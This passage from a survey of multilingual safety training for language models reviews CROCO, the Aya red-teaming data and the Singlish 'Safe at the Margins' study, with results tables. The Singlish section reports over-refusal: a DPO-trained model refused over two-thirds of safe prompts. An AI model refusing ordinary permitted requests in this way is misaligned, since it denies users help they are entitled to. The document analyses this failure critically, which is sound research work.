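A separate reward model can also score the answers. In *CROCO*, Zhang and colleagues translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and had the policy write 64 answers to each. They scored the answers with Skywork-Reward-V2, an accurate classifier trained on English preferences. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the answer with the score closest to two standard deviations below the mean became the rejected one. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

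Suppose the scores for a prompt have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. The method picks an answer with a score near −2, two standard deviations below the mean, as the rejected one, even if another answer scored −9. The worst answer may be gibberish, which would teach the policy little about the difference between a good answer and a mediocre one. When each language has its own training run, the reward model only has to rank answers within that language, so it doesn't matter if it gives all Danish answers higher scores than French ones.

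This experiment included a direct comparison between English and target-language data. The table shows how DPO changed the average score of EuroLLM 9B on language-understanding tasks:

| Training data | Danish | German | Spanish | French | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.8 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Target language | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.3 | +0.6 | +3.6 | +0.2 |

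Target-language preference data did better than English data in four of the six languages and had the higher average. Without Italian, however, English data has the higher average, 0.6 points against 0.3. The language of the comparisons made little difference for these well-resourced languages.

The researchers also trained separate models for Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. A language model used as a judge rated each one's open-ended answers above the original model's. A reward model trained on English can therefore provide a useful signal in languages with much less data, although all four use the Latin alphabet and none is as poorly resourced as Kamba. These tests didn't cover toxicity either.

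Gains were smaller when EuroLLM learned from another model's answers instead of its own. Supervised fine-tuning on translated data lowered scores in nearly every setting, by up to 11.3 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that bad translations do less harm to DPO because it learns from the difference between two answers, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy a single answer, including its flaws.

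They also tried generating and scoring new answers throughout training, but only in Danish. They found no benefit and suspect that the method amplified the reward model's biases. Dang and colleagues did find a benefit, using RLOO. The two studies used different models, reward models and algorithms, so it is unclear when the method helps.

### Prompts written by native speakers

The methods above rely on translated prompts, but the Aya red-teaming project began with harmful prompts from native speakers. Aakanksha and colleagues took 100 of these prompts in each language, half of them about local harms, and had Command R+ write variations. Two multilingual models answered each one, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The resulting 5,457 comparisons made up about 15% of the training data, and the rest covered general requests.

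They trained Aya 23 8B in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. GPT-4 and native speakers then judged how many of its answers to harmful prompts were harmful:

| Training | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 56.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% |
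| DPO alone | 22.3% | 38.3% |

Training clearly reduced harm whether native speakers or GPT-4 rated the answers, but the speakers rated about twice as many answers harmful. The paper treats the agreement between them as good, though they agreed on only 67% to 82% of answers. This is also a serious weakness in the preference data, because GPT-4 chose the preferred answers and may have approved some that speakers would have rejected.

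The reduction was 79% in Arabic, 72% in Hindi and 32% in French. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that the training helps most in languages that were underrepresented in the base model's data. That would support collecting multilingual data, but the experiment did not include a model trained only on English safety data, so English prompts might have produced much of the same improvement.

DPO after supervised fine-tuning made the model more helpful but slightly less safe, so the safety gain came mostly from supervised fine-tuning on good answers. The preference comparisons still helped to select those answers, since a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen answers produced more harmful output.

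### Singlish and the cost in refusals

Singlish is an English creole spoken in Singapore, with influences from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) turned texts from Singaporean online forums into prompts. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the unsafe prompts, using a list of harmful Singlish terms. The worse answers in the preference data came from SEA-Lion, the Llama 3 variant they were training. Singlish speakers therefore wrote the source texts but did not compare the answers.

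The researchers tested DPO and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked as good or bad and so doesn't need pairs. A classifier built for Singlish scored the responses to 12,500 unsafe prompts, and the researchers also counted refusals of 12,500 safe ones:

| Training | Toxic responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
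| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then KTO on unsafe prompts | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then KTO on all prompts | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

Lim and colleagues report a 99% reduction in toxicity, but that figure matches the refusal rate. In their best model, toxic responses fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. This may understate the improvement, because the model refused all but 0.4% of unsafe prompts. Nearly all its remaining "toxic" responses were therefore refusals that the classifier had flagged, perhaps because they repeated an offensive term.

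DPO produced the lowest toxicity in the table but refused more than two-thirds of the safe prompts. Its training data contained only unsafe prompts, for which refusing was always the better answer. KTO had the same problem when it trained on unsafe prompts alone, so the main cause was the lack of safe prompts. Developers who collect only unsafe prompts in a new language could cause the same failure.

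The benefit also carried over from Singlish to standard English, with toxic responses on ToxiGen falling from 19.5% to 5.9%. This is strong evidence that training on 25,000 suitable examples can reduce toxicity in an underserved variety of English, but the result may not extend to a language such as Hausa, which shares much less vocabulary with English than Singlish does.

### Is preference data the bottleneck?

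Safety context distillation has reduced harm without any preference comparisons. A strong model answers harmful prompts under written safety instructions, and a second model learns to give similar answers without the instructions. Aakanksha and colleagues report that an earlier Aya project used this method in several languages and reduced harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78–89%, according to human experts.

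As described, the method fits fine-tuning, because the second model learns from finished answers to prompts, although some researchers class it as pretraining. The result therefore doesn't show that safety has to be built in during pretraining. The 78–89% reduction was in harmful compliance and can't be read as a reduction in toxic continuations.

Shen and colleagues' reward model performed at chance level in low-resource languages, even though it had as many translated comparisons in those languages as in English. This is still the main evidence that preference data is not the bottleneck. Their evidence that pretraining is the bottleneck is weaker, because further multilingual pretraining did not narrow the gap in harmful answers, although more of it might have helped.

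With MPO, a newer model can become much safer in Swahili with only 100 translated pairs per language. Yang and colleagues found that general quality in Swahili can still remain far behind. A model may know enough Swahili to recognise and refuse a dangerous request but too little to answer an ordinary one well. If so, more preference data could improve safety but leave most of the quality gap, and closing that gap would take more Swahili text in pretraining.
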